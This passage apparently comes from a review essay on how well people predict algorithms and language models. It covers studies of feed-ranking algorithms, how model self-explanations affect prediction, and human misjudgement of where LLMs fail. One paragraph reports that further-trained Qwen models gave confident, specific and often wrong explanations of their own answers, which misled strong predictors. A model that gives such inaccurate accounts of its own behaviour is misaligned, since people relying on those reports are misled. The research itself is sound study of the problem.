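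Such coincidences also make it hard to show that the conditions are necessary. In an earlier version of the study, people predicted a ranking by likes divided by views significantly better than chance, although the researchers had classified it as not compact. Many participants were using other features that happened to give similar rankings. In a follow-up, the researchers chose posts without these correlations, and accuracy fell. For the main study, they dropped this algorithm and two others that they found hard to classify, and added many new ones. They preregistered the main study, but chose its algorithms knowing which ones had caused problems before.

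The researchers also made their own yes-or-no judgment about whether each algorithm met each condition. They gave reasons for every judgment, but some could have gone the other way. For example, they classified a ranking based on how much a post mentions time as unavailable, because nobody would expect it in a political feed. People's accuracy on that ranking was slightly above 60%. An independent measure would make the test stricter. Popowski and colleagues suggest asking people to list the rankings that come to mind when they see a feed, then counting how often the actual ranking appears.

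All the algorithms ranked political posts, which the researchers think made differences in the text easier to notice than in a mixed feed. Each pair also contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. Someone who can tell very good writing from very bad might be unable to say which of two average posts GPT-4o would prefer. The results support the three conditions as a good guide to when people will discover how an algorithm behaves, but "if and only if" is too strong a claim to base on a single setting with such easy comparisons.

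### What a formula would add

Because no participant saw a formula, the low score for the pronoun ranking means that people failed to discover the rule. Anyone who knew it could count the pronouns in two posts within seconds. The ratio in the table would also be much easier to predict with the formula. Suppose one post has 3,000 likes, 100 retweets and 50,000 views, and another has 500 likes, 10 retweets and 10,000 views. The formula gives

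(3,000 − 20 × 100) / 50,000 = 0.02
(500 − 20 × 10) / 10,000 = 0.03

so the second post ranks higher, although it has fewer likes, retweets and views. Few people would work this out from a feed, but with the formula it takes a minute. The study therefore doesn't measure how much visible weights would help. In the apartment and worksheet experiments, people had the formula and struggled with the arithmetic instead.

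A formula has its greatest advantage on unusual inputs. A person's concept and an algorithm may agree on almost every ordinary post but disagree on a strange one. The researchers' instructions to GPT-4o described good writing as well reasoned, clear, and free of jargon and excessive length. A brilliant legal argument full of technical terms fits only part of this description, so a person can't tell from the concept of good writing how GPT-4o will score it. A pronoun count gives a definite answer for the argument, as it does for any other post. In the apartment experiments, too, people guessed the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment better when they could see the model's two weights than when they had only their own sense of the apartment's value.

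Popowski and colleagues accept that predicting an algorithm's errors often requires some knowledge of how it works inside. But the formula helps only people who can obtain its inputs and finish the calculation, and even a linear model may not allow this, as Lipton's engineered features show. For most posts in a feed, a rough concept that people actually use could give better predictions than an exact formula that goes unused.

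### Predicting a language model's answers

A language model has no short formula, so people have to predict its answers from what they know about the subject and about the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether the model's own explanations help. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and the answer given by a "robot", which was GPT-4, then predicted the robot's answer to a changed question. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" They were told to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own.

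Explanations made people's predictions more accurate. They also helped two language models that did the same task, and the size of the gain depended on the kind of change and on which model was predicting. The weaker model's accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger model's by about 15, because the stronger model could already predict more of the answers without explanations. People who know the subject well might also gain less from an explanation than people who don't.

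Explanations may help less when the behavior is unusual. Two other studies that used language models as predictors reached opposite results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models explained how they had classified items in structured tables, and their explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, this corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined mistakes and other unusual behavior on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors foresee the models' answers to changed prompts. After the Qwen models were trained further to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

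The difference between typical and unusual cases could explain these opposite results, but so could the difference between tables and open-ended prompts. People might also respond differently from the predictors. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict the answer without using the explanation.

### Predicting where a language model will fail

Predicting a model's mistakes often requires judging how hard a task is for the model, but tasks that are hard for people may be easy for models, and vice versa. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives the example of a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly but GPT-4o often got wrong, although systems built on language models have scored over 90% in a Japanese quiz competition. Newer models still make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026)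 tested 18 models on basic tasks and traced about three-quarters of their wrong answers to misreading an image. Of 303 counting errors, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element. Someone who assumes that a capable model must have a skill as simple as counting would not expect these errors.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people judge a model's chances on one question after seeing it succeed or fail on another. The judgments followed consistent patterns that the models' performance often didn't match. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions that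 people chose to give them. A model's success on a difficult question can lead people to trust it with an easier one that it gets wrong.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 participants an AI tool for drawing diagrams and inserted errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of its output, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used the tool less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment measured use, so participants may have noticed that the tool failed at easy tasks and kept using it anyway.

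People can learn to anticipate some model failures that have something in common. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for such patterns in errors on 4,900 school math problems, sorted into 49 skills. They considered a skill worth warning people about if the model got at least a third of the problems in that skill wrong. Five skills met that threshold for GPT-3.5, and they accounted for 37.6% of its errors. In a user study, teaching people a model's failure patterns improved their predictions of when it would fail, but not the answers they gave with the model's help.

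GPT-4o, the better model, had only one such skill. One skill is easier to remember, but it accounted for just 11.2% of the model's errors on these problems, so a person who had learned the pattern perfectly would still have no warning of the rest.
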